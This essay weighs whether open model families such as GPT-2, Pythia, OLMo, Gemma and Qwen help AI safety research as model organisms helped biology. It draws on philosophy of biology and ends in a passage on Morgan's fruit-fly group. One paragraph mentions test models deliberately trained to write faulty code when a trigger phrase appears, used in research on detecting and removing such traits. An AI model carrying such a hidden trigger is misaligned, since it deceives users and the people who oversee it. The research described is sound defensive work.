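# Do shared open AI models speed up safety research the way model organisms sped up biology?

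## What model organisms and open model families are

Model organisms are non-human species that many biologists study in common, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the thale cress *Arabidopsis thaliana* and the laboratory mouse. Biologists study them mainly in the hope that the results will hold for other species, including humans. In a loosely similar way, much research on the safety of artificial intelligence uses a handful of language models that anyone can download, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

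The comparison comes up in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output, and in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In principle, both could gain from a shared object of study, as genetics gained from the fruit fly, because groups could build on each other's tools and measurements and check disputed results on the same material. The gain would show up as follow-on research, meaning later work that uses or builds on a released material, model or result. Assessing the evidence for that gain first requires some definitions, because "model organism" has a fairly strict sense in biology and two different senses in AI.

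### From laboratory animal to model organism

Many animals used in experiments are not model organisms. The physiologist August Krogh observed in 1929 that for many problems there is an animal that makes them easiest to study. Physiologists used the squid *Loligo*, for example, because its main nerve fibre is so thick that they could easily control the voltage across it. They didn't need a standardized squid or a database about it. Philosophers of biology call a species used this way an experimental organism, or a Krogh organism.

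Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, describe what sets model organisms apart. Researchers have turned a wild species into a standard strain that varies as little as possible, so that distant laboratories can work on nearly identical animals. Small size, short generations, large broods and a genome that is easy to alter all help. Researchers also rely on shared infrastructure, including stock centres, which keep and send out specimens, and databases such as FlyBase and WormBase, which collect each laboratory's findings.

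Ankeny and Leonelli put as much weight on the people who study the organism. A model organism community expects its members to deposit material, supply data, and make both available to everyone else almost immediately; *Arabidopsis* researchers call this "share and survive". There are "worm people" and "weed people" who meet every year, but no "pigeon people", although many scientists have worked on pigeons. The worm community also wants an account of the whole animal, from genes to development to physiology, that can serve as a reference point for comparing species, while pigeon researchers want an answer about behaviour or metabolism.

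In practice the label also depends on money and policy. The US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list in 2000 and had extended it to thirteen species by 2007. The list includes the frog *Xenopus*, although Ankeny and Leonelli say its long generation time practically rules out the genetic analysis that model organism work calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) applies the term more loosely, to any organism that stands in for another, on a scale from minimal to complex. Martín-Villuendas points out in *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* (2026) that an experimental organism may become a model organism once shared knowledge, equipment and a community develop around it.

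The stricter definition is more useful for a comparison with AI. Many AI researchers clearly download the same models, but it is less clear whether they have developed standards, shared tools and habits of contributing back, as biologists did with the worm.

### Scope and target

Ankeny and Leonelli also distinguish an organism's representational target, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its representational scope, the range of other organisms to which they expect the results to extend. People tend to conflate the two when they call an organism "representative". In Ankeny and Leonelli's example, the anatomist Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs in the 1600s. The target was respiration, and the scope was mammals, whose lungs are more complicated than a frog's but have a comparable basic structure.

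Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2026), in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, argue that scope belongs to each model biologists build from an organism, not to the species as a whole, and criticise Ankeny and Leonelli on this point. Work on the same mouse might produce a model of one process that holds only for mice and their near relatives, and a model of another process that holds for nearly all animals.

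Biologists also can't tell how far a finding extends from evolutionary relatedness alone. In *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, Athéa and Heck (2026) use the example of exocytosis, the process by which cells release substances through their outer membrane. Its mechanisms are strikingly similar in single-celled organisms and human nerve cells, yet mouse and human synapses differ in some key proteins. They conclude that common descent makes it plausible at the outset that a finding extends to other species, but that only comparison across several organisms can establish that it does.

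Both terms fit AI models well. Suppose a researcher works out how GPT-2 completes a phrase that appeared earlier in a text. The target is that ability, and the scope might be the larger versions of GPT-2, every model of the same general design, or the strongest systems now in use. A finding transfers when it holds on a model other than the one it was made on. AI researchers can expect transfer because most language models share a broad design and learn from overlapping text, but they can't appeal to common ancestry as biologists can.

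### What researchers examine inside a model

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017.

The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one use to the next. A "12-billion-parameter model" has 12 billion of them. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input.

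*Attention heads* are components within a layer. Each one brings information from earlier positions in the text to the position the model is processing, and some specialise, for example in looking up what followed the last occurrence of the same word. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts, often heads in different layers, that together carry out one identifiable task. Researchers usually trace a circuit by intervening on its parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts, one asking for the capital of France and one for the capital of Italy. A researcher copies the activations of one component from the Italian prompt into the French one. If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the country.

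A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, because a probe detects correlations.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to split another model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, so interpretability researchers adopted sparse autoencoders in the hope that features would be easier to name. But rebuilding the activations from these features loses information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained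 with a tenth of its computing power.

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Customers use a closed model over the internet and ordinarily get back only text, so outsiders cannot probe the model or trace its circuits. Most frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are closed. This is the most obvious reason so much interpretability research is done on a few open families.

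### Degrees of openness

A model family is a group of related models from one developer, usually in several sizes. Developers differ widely in what they release along with the models, but people call all of these releases "open".

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers can then run the model, record its activations, fit probes and sparse autoencoders, and train it further, but the parameters alone are not enough to find out where a behaviour came from. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quotes the institute's James Landay calling such releases "open distribution". OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) likewise describes Meta's Llama 2, the release that made open weights a mainstream business strategy, as "never open source".

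A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training data and training code. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts models into classes by how much is released. The middle class adds the complete training and testing code to the model, and the top class, "open science", also adds the raw training data, log files and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

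Researchers need a model's training data to interpret some experiments. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in research on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. The leading studies start from open-weight models whose developers have not revealed the earlier training text. If that text contains the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as real ones do, and nobody outside the company can establish what the model learned from the rewards. Researchers can check for this overlap when the training data are public. *Who gets to understand AI?* (Ai2, 2026) reports that a team from Arb Research and several universities searched the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model, and used its checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress.

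Even the framework's top class does not include models trained from several seeds. A *seed* is the random starting point of a training run, so two seeds give two models with the same design and data. A result from a single seed is a little like a result from a single animal. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of five sizes from nine new seeds each and compared them with the originals. Average scores hardly varied, but by the end of training two seeds of the same model agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, and a researcher with only one of those runs could not have known it was unusual.

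### Pythia, and the families built as products

Pythia is the clearest case of a model family designed for research. A family built for controlled comparison is called a suite. EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community of volunteers, led the work. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed existing families in *Pythia* and found none that combined public data, a known training order and consistent design across sizes. GPT-2 also offered only one checkpoint per model.

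The team trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed, for a total of sixteen models. All models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same data in the same order. Each training step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run took 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. The team saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. This gives 154 checkpoints per model, and researchers can reconstruct exactly which text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

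Biderman and colleagues used the same layer design and batch size for every Pythia model to allow controlled comparisons. Engineers generally advised against that layer design for small models, which are also normally trained with smaller batches. The team expected to lose some performance, but Pythia did about as well as OPT, Meta's comparable family.

The control makes otherwise impractical experiments possible. In one, the team repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from a late checkpoint, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test. Another tested whether a passage's place in the training order affects the chance that a model memorises it, and found that it does not. A third result required many model sizes and many checkpoints. After about 65,000 steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions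 whose terms were common in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern, as did earlier checkpoints of the large ones.

Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma were built for people to use. Google's *Gemma (base)* recommends the models for summarising and answering questions, permits commercial use, and says they share research and technology with Gemini, Google's main closed line. This helps safety research because the models are stronger than Pythia and closer to what the public uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* also offers versions from before and after the training that teaches the model to follow instructions, so researchers can compare them.

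The product families lack a record of how they were made and any promise of continuity. Google (2026) has published only a summary of Gemma 4's training content, which states that Gemma 4 is not a modification of an earlier model. A laboratory that has spent a year on Gemma 3 therefore has to start again or stay with the older model. Supply also depends on company strategy. According to GeekWire's *Open weight debate*, Mark Zuckerberg has signalled that Meta, which championed open weights from 2023, may move away from them. Copies that people have already downloaded would stay unchanged, but fly geneticists rarely have to worry about a supplier withdrawing their organism at all.

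OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), aims to combine openness with strong performance. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) dates OLMo's three generations to February 2024, November 2024 and November 2025. Ai2 released the third in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with its data, code and all intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger reasoning model performs close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

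### Two meanings of "model organism" in AI

Sharkey and colleagues use "model organism" in roughly the biologists' sense. They ask which network should be the fruit fly of interpretability, the one that everybody studies and can check results against. Many alignment researchers use the term for a model deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. They use these models to study how such a trait arises and whether it can be detected or removed.

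Jessica Bolker's *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* draws a similar distinction in biology, between organisms that serve as examples of a larger group and those that substitute for one specific target. The zebrafish is an example of a vertebrate. A mouse with the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, a case that Athéa and Heck discuss, is a substitute for a human patient, and it has symptoms only because someone altered its genome. The two kinds need different justifications, because an example should be typical of its group, while a substitute has to reproduce the relevant part of the disease and it matters less whether the rest of the animal is typical.

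To avoid confusion, "model organism" here means only a living species. A *standard model* is a network that many groups study, and a *purpose-trained test model* is a network with an implanted fault. A standard model can also be the starting point for a test model, because researchers usually make test models by further training Llama, Qwen or another open-weight model.

### Five candidates for a standard model

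According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field has not agreed on a standard model. Their ideal model would be open source, easy and cheap to use, and representative of a broad range of systems and phenomena. It would also have a repeatable training process, open data, and several copies trained from different seeds. They add that the networks used so far, including GPT-2, meet only some of these conditions.

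| Family | Open | Cheap to use | Representative | Repeatable training | Several seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights only | Yes | Weakly: a 2019 design | No, though outsiders have retrained two sizes on substitute data | Only in the retrained versions, five per size |
| Pythia | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Yes, except the largest sizes | Partly: older design, English text, weak small models | Yes | Ten per size, up to 410 million parameters |
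| OLMo | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Smaller sizes | Fairly: near the level of open-weight models of its size | Yes, at high cost | No, one main run per size |
| Gemma | Weights only | Smaller sizes | Fairly: a current product related to Gemini | No | No |
| Qwen | Weights only | Smaller sizes | Fairly: a current product | No | No |

The entries under "representative" are the most open to dispute, because they depend on the target. GPT-2 may work well for studying a basic mechanism that every transformer learns early, but it is useless for studying how a model reasons at length before answering. Designs have also changed. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that OLMo 3 normalises its activations at a different point in each layer from GPT-2 and Pythia, a small change that could still matter to someone comparing circuits. The GPT-2 models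 in the table that a Stanford team retrained also appear in that paper. Like laboratory strains, they have names, such as Alias, Battlestar and Caprica.

Recent studies suggest that researchers who need checkpoints are moving towards OLMo and keeping Pythia for comparison. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo 2 for its main experiments, as the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints, and two Pythia models to check that the results are not specific to OLMo 2. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes Pythia as an earlier generation, but leaves out sizes below 410 million parameters because they perform too poorly.

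The extra Pythia seeds stop at 410 million parameters, so that is the only size that has several seeds and also met that study's standard. Larger models lack extra seeds mostly because of computing costs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from the first step to the finished reasoning model, at $2.75 million. By their figures, ten seeds of the base model alone would cost roughly $20 million.

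## Three answers to the question

Researchers have not agreed on a standard model, but they have worked on GPT-2, Llama and a few other open families long enough to disagree about the results. Some think these models have sped up safety research. Others worry that concentrating on a few convenient models has narrowed the field and produced findings that don't hold in other models. One could also reject the comparison with biology, on the grounds that language models lack the features that made the fruit fly useful and that any benefit has some other cause.

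No single author defends any of these positions in full. The case for faster progress combines one argument for releasing weights with another for building research suites. The researchers who warn about narrowing also want a standard model. The case against the comparison draws on philosophers of biology and AI researchers, some of whom would reject its conclusion.

### The case for faster progress

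In 2023 many alignment researchers thought that releasing the weights of language models did more harm than good, and some lobbied governments to restrict it. One argument against them, from within the same community, had four premises:

1. Progress in alignment will come mostly from practical work on real models, not from a theoretical breakthrough.
2. Researchers can do almost none of this work without the weights.
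3. Most people who could do the work are outside the leading companies.
4. Outsiders can get weights only when somebody publishes them.

If all four are true, open releases speed up alignment research and a ban would slow it down. The third premise depends on a rough head count. In 2023 the largest companies probably each had at most about 50 people working on interpretability and alignment, a few hundred in total, while universities and hobbyist communities had far more people able to contribute. Company researchers may well produce more per person, but they work in large teams and follow one another's projects closely. Doctoral students and hobbyists try many unrelated ideas, including some good ones that no company team would have tried.

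If everybody had stopped releasing large models in 2019, the last open language model of any size would have been Google's BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Researchers could still have trained probes on BERT, as many did, and traced circuits in image-recognition networks. But almost all the interpretability research on text-generating models would be missing, because researchers did it on GPT-2 and Llama. That includes much of the work on sparse autoencoders, to which small groups outside the companies contributed, and the finding that people can steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. Outsiders would also have missed the burst of experiments with human feedback that followed Llama's release in 2023. Until then, only the large companies had done much of this work.

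The thought experiment doesn't show that researchers needed the models they used. Without GPT-2, some would have trained small models of their own. Sharkey and colleagues mention one such case, a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only afterward. Companies might also have let selected outsiders examine closed models. The thought experiment also assumes that non-profit groups such as EleutherAI released nothing, though they had their own reasons to publish. If only the companies had stopped, the loss would have been smaller. But researchers can't use a transformer that only adds numbers to study how a model stores facts or how human feedback changes it, and few universities could have paid to train a larger one.

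The 2023 argument also depended on open models staying well behind the best closed ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writes that that summer's Chinese releases appear to be a major step towards closing the gap. Anyone who accepted the argument on that condition has reason to reconsider it. But the condition concerns whether open releases are safe on balance, and they could speed up research even if they are not.

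Biderman and colleagues made a different argument when they released Pythia. Researchers can study a finished model with only its weights, but the Pythia team wanted to know how models change during training and with size. They noted that earlier research on this had overwhelmingly used models or checkpoints that were not public. Among the public families, some OPT models had as few as two checkpoints, BLOOM had eight and GPT-Neo had thirty, compared with Pythia's 154.

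They could now find out when models begin to do better on questions whose terms are common in the training text. Earlier studies had relied on the few models with public data, such as GPT-J and BLOOM, which did not have enough checkpoints to show when the effect began. The twin versions of each model also let them test the common belief that removing duplicates from the training text improves a model. They found no clear benefit, contrary to several earlier papers.

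Companies that keep their own checkpoints could have run the same experiments in private, but outsiders could not have checked the results. A challenge to an accepted view, like the one about duplicates, is worth much more when other people can repeat the test.

Some benefits would appear only if many groups worked on the same model. Sharkey and colleagues expect that researchers could then compare each new result with earlier work on that network and gradually build up experimental tools. They point out that biologists who want to image particular neurons in a mouse already have good hypotheses about which proteins to label. Interpretability researchers have good reason to want a similar base of knowledge, because different teams have published conflicting explanations of the same phenomenon, and some convincing accounts of what a component does later turned out to be false. These benefits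 are a forecast of what a standard model would do for the field, not a record of what GPT-2 has done.

### The case that the field has narrowed

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations behind a model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that the vast majority of this research up to early 2025 dealt with three broad types of network: image recognisers of one design, BERT and its relatives, and text generators like GPT. They regard it as an open question how far the findings extend. Future frontier models may have other designs, and will probably handle images as well as text.

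They see two ways standard models could mislead researchers. People who study a network for its own sake may learn true things about its structure that help nobody make an AI system safer. The second problem is incentives. If a method succeeds on a small model, or on one narrow task inside a larger one, its inventors can publish it and others will refine it, whether or not it would work in the settings that matter for safety. A method that looks unimpressive on small models, meanwhile, may never get the attention needed to show that it works on large ones.

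Convenience already played a part in Pythia's design. The team used separate weights for turning tokens into activations and activations back into tokens, because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier. They trained only on English because they could vouch for the contents of the Pile but not for those of existing multilingual datasets, and because they lacked equally thorough tests for other languages. These choices were sensible for a baseline, but they may limit how well results transfer to other models. A method that depends on the separate weights may work less well on a model that uses one set for both purposes, and a finding about an English-only model may not hold for a multilingual one.

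Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the worry as a sampling problem. Each model results from a particular design, a random starting point and a body of training text, and researchers can examine only a tiny part of the possible combinations. To draw general conclusions, they need a representative sample. Cognitive scientists have faced the same difficulty because they long relied on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but they can at least say which population they should have sampled. Trott argues that interpretability researchers have no clear principles for deciding what a representative sample of language models would be, and that developers built the available models for particular research projects or for commercial reasons, not to form such a sample.

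How much this matters depends on which models researchers want to learn about. Trott has in mind all possible language models, which is the right choice for a general science of language models. Safety researchers mostly care about the models that companies deploy or soon will, which resemble one another far more than a random sample of possible models would. Llama and Qwen may therefore represent deployed models decently, even if they represent possible models poorly. This is harder to claim for GPT-2, and it will become harder to claim for any current model if companies change their designs.

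A young field also may not need breadth. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) recommends deep study of single models and takes its examples from neurology. Brenda Milner studied one patient, H.M., for more than fifty years, and the case revealed the hippocampus's role in forming memories. Averages over many patients with different injuries would have hidden that role. The paper adds that neuroscientists eventually recognised that they needed both single cases, to suggest how the brain is organised, and group studies, to test how general those suggestions are.

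By that standard, years of work on GPT-2 are not a mistake, as long as somebody then does the equivalent of the group study. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this often doesn't happen. They argue that because nearly all the research concerns transformers, it does not separate what is true of transformers from what is true of models in general.

Trott also considers whether software that automatically found the circuits in any new model would remove the need to extrapolate from an old one, but argues that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of so many results. That is a good reason for scientists to want such a theory, but a safety team with this software could examine the model it was about to release without one. The choice of standard model would then matter mainly for the software, since its makers would have to develop and test it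 on some model.

Neither Trott nor Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up shared models. Trott asks for more open models with controlled training and recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 in the meantime. Sharkey and colleagues want a standard model and want researchers to pursue practical goals alongside it. They object to the limits of the models now in use and to studying only those models. Neither paper tries to show that a small field would have learned more by studying more models, which would be necessary to establish that concentration has done net harm.

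### Problems with the comparison

The most sceptical case runs roughly as follows:

1. Biologists gained from model organisms because they kept working on the same species for decades, and each result made the next one cheaper.
2. Developers replace language models within a few years.
3. Companies mostly decide which models exist, for reasons that have little to do with research.
4. Biologists can extend a result to other species because species share ancestors, and language models do not.
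5. So AI researchers have little reason to expect the gains that biologists had, and whatever open models have contributed must have another explanation.

The premise about replacement has good support. Biecek and colleagues complain that interest in a model drops sharply once another beats it on the leaderboards, even while many people still use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the standardisation of the laboratory rat to 1906 and quotes the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's remark that model organisms "can survive the disappearance of entire research programs".

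The best counterexample also comes from Biecek and colleagues, who argue that *induction heads*, the attention heads in GPT-2 that look up what followed the last occurrence of the same word, remain relevant to understanding GPT-4, while the tests that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 are now useless. If so, knowledge of a mechanism can outlast the model it came from. A laboratory can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same copy of GPT-2, which a fly geneticist can't do with a fly. Replacing models does the most damage if findings don't transfer to the new ones. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers would then have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

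The premise about commercial aims is also largely true. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own, and asks who will keep paying for them. Volunteers can write open-source software with little money, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy is behind much of the current supply, but stresses that outsiders can't know how much the Chinese laboratories depend on the state.

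Research on model organisms also depended on funders. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worm and *Arabidopsis* communities kept their stock centres and databases going through skilful management, public relations and regularly updated arguments to funders. Researchers working on the frog *Xenopus* struggled to build this support early on. But biologists mostly had to persuade public agencies, which exist to fund research. A company that releases a model usually has other purposes, and can lose interest in it without consulting the scientists who depend on it. Pythia and OLMo are exceptions, because non-profit groups built them for research.

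The objection about ancestry is the most serious, because it concerns whether researchers are entitled to generalise at all. Levy and Currie's *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* distinguishes three ways of applying a finding from one organism to others. Biologists can look for the same thing directly in the other species, using the first organism only as a guide to what to look for. They can use what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence, inferring from a broad similarity between several species that they are probably alike in a more specific way. Or they can appeal to descent, assuming that related species have kept what their common ancestor had. This lets biologists extrapolate without knowing much about how the other species works, and Levy and Currie consider it unique to biology, or nearly so.

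Neural networks share no evolutionary history with the animals and people they sometimes stand in for, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises as a problem. It cites a 2021 argument by Hardalupas that these networks are closer to Krogh organisms, which are convenient for studying a particular problem but provide no principled basis for wider conclusions. The same problem can arise when one network stands in for another, because even successive generations of one family, such as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, may share no inherited weights.

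Shared design, data and training objectives might justify generalizing from one AI model to others, as common descent does for organisms. Levy and Currie's example of circumstantial evidence helps show how. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse from experiments on the squid. The nerve's membrane becomes more permeable to sodium and then to potassium, and the resulting flow of ions produces the signal. They thought the mechanism might be general because changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and the hearts of mammals. Their reasoning did not rely on common descent, and the squid was not a model organism in the strict sense.

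Language models also have broadly similar designs, share much of their training text and start with the same task, predicting the next token. A mechanism that follows from these common features should appear in many models. Trott suggests looking for mechanisms closely connected to tokens and to predicting them, and induction heads are a good candidate because keeping track of earlier sequences is an obvious way to predict what comes next. Levy and Currie give a similar rule of thumb for organisms, that the more basic a feature is, the less likely it is to have changed during evolution. Trott also cites a 2024 hypothesis by Huh and colleagues that models represent the world in more similar ways as they get larger and train on more data.

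Biecek and colleagues report that people have made more than 180,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. They propose a catalogue of each model's parentage, so that people could trace a bias or a circuit from a parent to its descendants. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that further training mostly strengthens circuits the model already has. If that is generally true, a finding about Qwen should extend to its derivatives for much the same reason that a finding about one species extends to its close relatives. This kind of descent links many of the models on the internet, but it doesn't connect open families to separately trained frontier models.

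When models share only a design and a task, there is less reason to expect them to work the same way, because these are more like a shared environment than a shared ancestor. Bats and birds both fly, but their wings are built differently. Trott likewise notes that different systems often perform the same computation in different ways. Two models that both repeat earlier sequences may use different parts to do it. Hodgkin and Huxley also had measurements from many organisms that bore directly on their question, which is better evidence than a general resemblance. The common features also don't cover everything researchers want to study. Recent models go through later stages of training that GPT-2 never had, and many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers may arise in those stages.

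But ancestry alone isn't enough in biology either, and Levy and Currie point out that biologists often avoid saying exactly how far a result extends. AI researchers can test much that biologists have to infer. They can run the same experiment on several open models, or retrain a small model with one thing changed, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of the mouse. Without common descent, AI researchers lack a useful starting assumption and must test more, but their results may still extend to other models.

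### Access or a standard

Open models could have helped safety research even if the comparison with biology fails. *Access* means that researchers outside a company can get the weights of a reasonably capable model. *Standardisation* means that many of them choose the same model and build shared tools, data and records around it. Biologists, too, can have access without full standardisation. Many laboratories work on planarian flatworms and axolotls, but Ankeny and Leonelli do not count them as model organisms, because they lack some of the shared practices and resources that support the fly and the worm.

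The 2023 argument for open release is entirely about access, so it would hold just as well if every doctoral student worked on a different model. One of its premises, that outsiders are valuable because they pursue unrelated ideas, is even a reason for them to do so. Biderman and colleagues argue instead for careful control over how a suite of models is made. A single team could learn a lot from Pythia's checkpoints even if nobody else used them. Only the benefits that Sharkey and colleagues expect, such as checking results against earlier work on the same network, require many groups to share a model. The many good papers on GPT-2 are therefore evidence that access is valuable, but they don't show that researchers gained anything by all choosing GPT-2.

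Evidence for standardisation would have to show that researchers who start on a heavily studied model get further than those who start on an equally open and capable model that few people have examined. It would also have to show that later papers use the measurements and tools from earlier ones rather than merely citing them.

Biecek and colleagues doubt that much of this happens now. They say findings about particular models are scattered across papers, blog posts and internal documents, where people working on related models rarely see them. One of the few counterexamples they give is Neuronpedia, an open platform where researchers can look up and annotate the sparse autoencoder features of several models. They want a Wikipedia-like repository of findings, independent of any single company, but warn that it would quickly lose its value without steady funding and upkeep.

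The distinction affects what funders and governments should do. If only access matters, the priority is to keep capable open weights available, and it makes little difference whose they are. If standardisation matters as well, somebody has to choose a few models, maintain their tools and catalogues for many years, and persuade other researchers to keep using those models after stronger ones appear.

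### What divides the three answers

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

1. *Has research really concentrated on a few models?* The benefits of a standard and the dangers of narrowing both depend on it. If researchers have in fact spread their work over dozens of families, access is the likelier explanation for any progress. Publication counts can help, but a paper that runs one test on twelve models and a paper that dissects GPT-2 for thirty pages would both count as using GPT-2.

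2. *Did findings come sooner than they would have otherwise?* An answer requires an estimate of what researchers would have done without the shared models, including the small ones they could have trained and the access that companies might have granted. Someone who rejects the comparison with biology can still answer yes, and give the credit to access.

3. *Do findings transfer?* If they usually do, a narrow choice of models costs little and the missing common ancestor hardly matters. The answer may depend on what counts as the same finding. Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond: in what they do, where they sit, when they appear during training, how they interact with other parts, and what geometric arrangement they have. In Trott's own test on Pythia, one simple kind of attention head matched far better in timing than in position.

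4. *Does the work help with frontier models?* A finding could hold for every open family and still be of no use on a closed model that is much more capable. The opposite could also happen. A company might take a method that outsiders developed on Llama and use it successfully on its own strongest model, even though none of the specific findings about Llama carried over.

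## How shared organisms sped up biology

The comparison between open models and model organisms depends on the claim that biologists learned faster because they worked on the same species. The best examples are the fruit fly and the nematode worm, where one group's results repeatedly made the next group's experiments easier. Economists have also measured what happens when biologists suddenly get easier access to living material made by others. These studies are better evidence about causes, but they address a narrower question.

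### From mutant flies to gene maps

Around 1910, biologists saw fruit flies mainly as material for student projects, because the flies were cheap, stayed active through the winter and were easy to replace when students killed them. According to Kohler (1999), Thomas Hunt Morgan, a biologist at Columbia University in New York, brought them into his laboratory to test a theory that intense selection pushes a species into a period of rapid mutation, not to study genes. He had no success for about two years, until mutants began to appear in the first months of 1910. The most striking had white eyes instead of red. Kohler's paper, *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, summarises his book *Lords of the Fly*, the standard history of Morgan's group.

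Kohler thinks visible mutations appeared because the experiment was so large. They occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, and most earlier studies had involved only hundreds of flies. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies to find some, but he only wanted to know whether inbreeding made the flies less fertile. To save time, he counted pupae and did not inspect many adults.

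The white-eyed flies led Morgan to accept that genes are located on particular chromosomes, a conclusion he had resisted. Why Evolution Is True's *Fruit fly central* (2020) describes the crosses. When Morgan mated white-eyed females with red-eyed males, all the sons had white eyes and all the daughters had red. When he mated white-eyed males with red-eyed females, all the offspring had red eyes, but half the sons of those daughters had white. This makes sense if the gene is on the X chromosome and one normal copy is enough for red eyes. A male gets his only X from his mother, so a white-eyed mother has only white-eyed sons. Her daughters also get a normal copy from their father. In the second cross, the daughters carry one copy of each kind and pass the white one to half their sons.

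In May 1912 Thomas Hunt Morgan's students Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges began to map where the genes lie. Chromosomes come in pairs, and when a female fly makes eggs, the two in a pair can swap matching segments, which geneticists call crossing over. A swap is more likely to separate two genes that are far apart, so the share of offspring with a new combination of traits indicates the distance between the genes. If crossing over separates genes A and B in 5% of offspring, B and C in 3%, and A and C in about 8%, then B must lie between A and C.

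Mapping genes led to the discovery of more genes to map. The estimates became more precise as the group counted more flies, so it ran very large experiments. These turned up new mutants, each of which took another large experiment to map. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The genes already on the map also served as landmarks for locating new ones.

Morgan's earlier method worked less well than mapping. He sorted mutants by the part of the body they affected and wrote something like a chemical formula for each, listing the factors that were present or absent. He had to revise the old formulas whenever a new mutant appeared, whereas new mutants could simply be added to a map.

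Morgan's group needed more uniform flies for mapping, because the same cross could give different results with flies from different places, or with different food or temperatures. Many biologists already suspected that the group had given up the important questions about embryos and evolution to collect data about chromosomes. If other laboratories had failed to get the same numbers, they might have concluded that mapping worked only at Columbia. Bridges spent about a decade building standard stocks, with chromosomes assembled from many different flies, that gave the ratios Mendel's theory predicted. But the stocks were built for one kind of question, and the sceptics were right that the group had narrowed its subject to get these results.

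### Why the fly people shared

Morgan's group sent free mutant flies to any qualified researcher who asked, including mutants it had not yet written about. The rules were mostly unwritten. Anyone who received flies had to supply flies in return if asked and tell the donor what experiments they planned. It was polite to ask before using a stock somebody had built for a special purpose. A person could claim a problem for a while, but the flies belonged to everybody. When the geneticist Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem they had both started on, Sturtevant answered sharply that nobody had copyright on a problem.

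Credit went to whoever first made an idea work in an experiment, even if someone else had suggested it. This suited Bridges and Sturtevant, who worked steadily and published a lot. Hermann Muller, who had ideas quickly but preferred experiments that took years, came to believe that Morgan had invented the rule to deny him credit.

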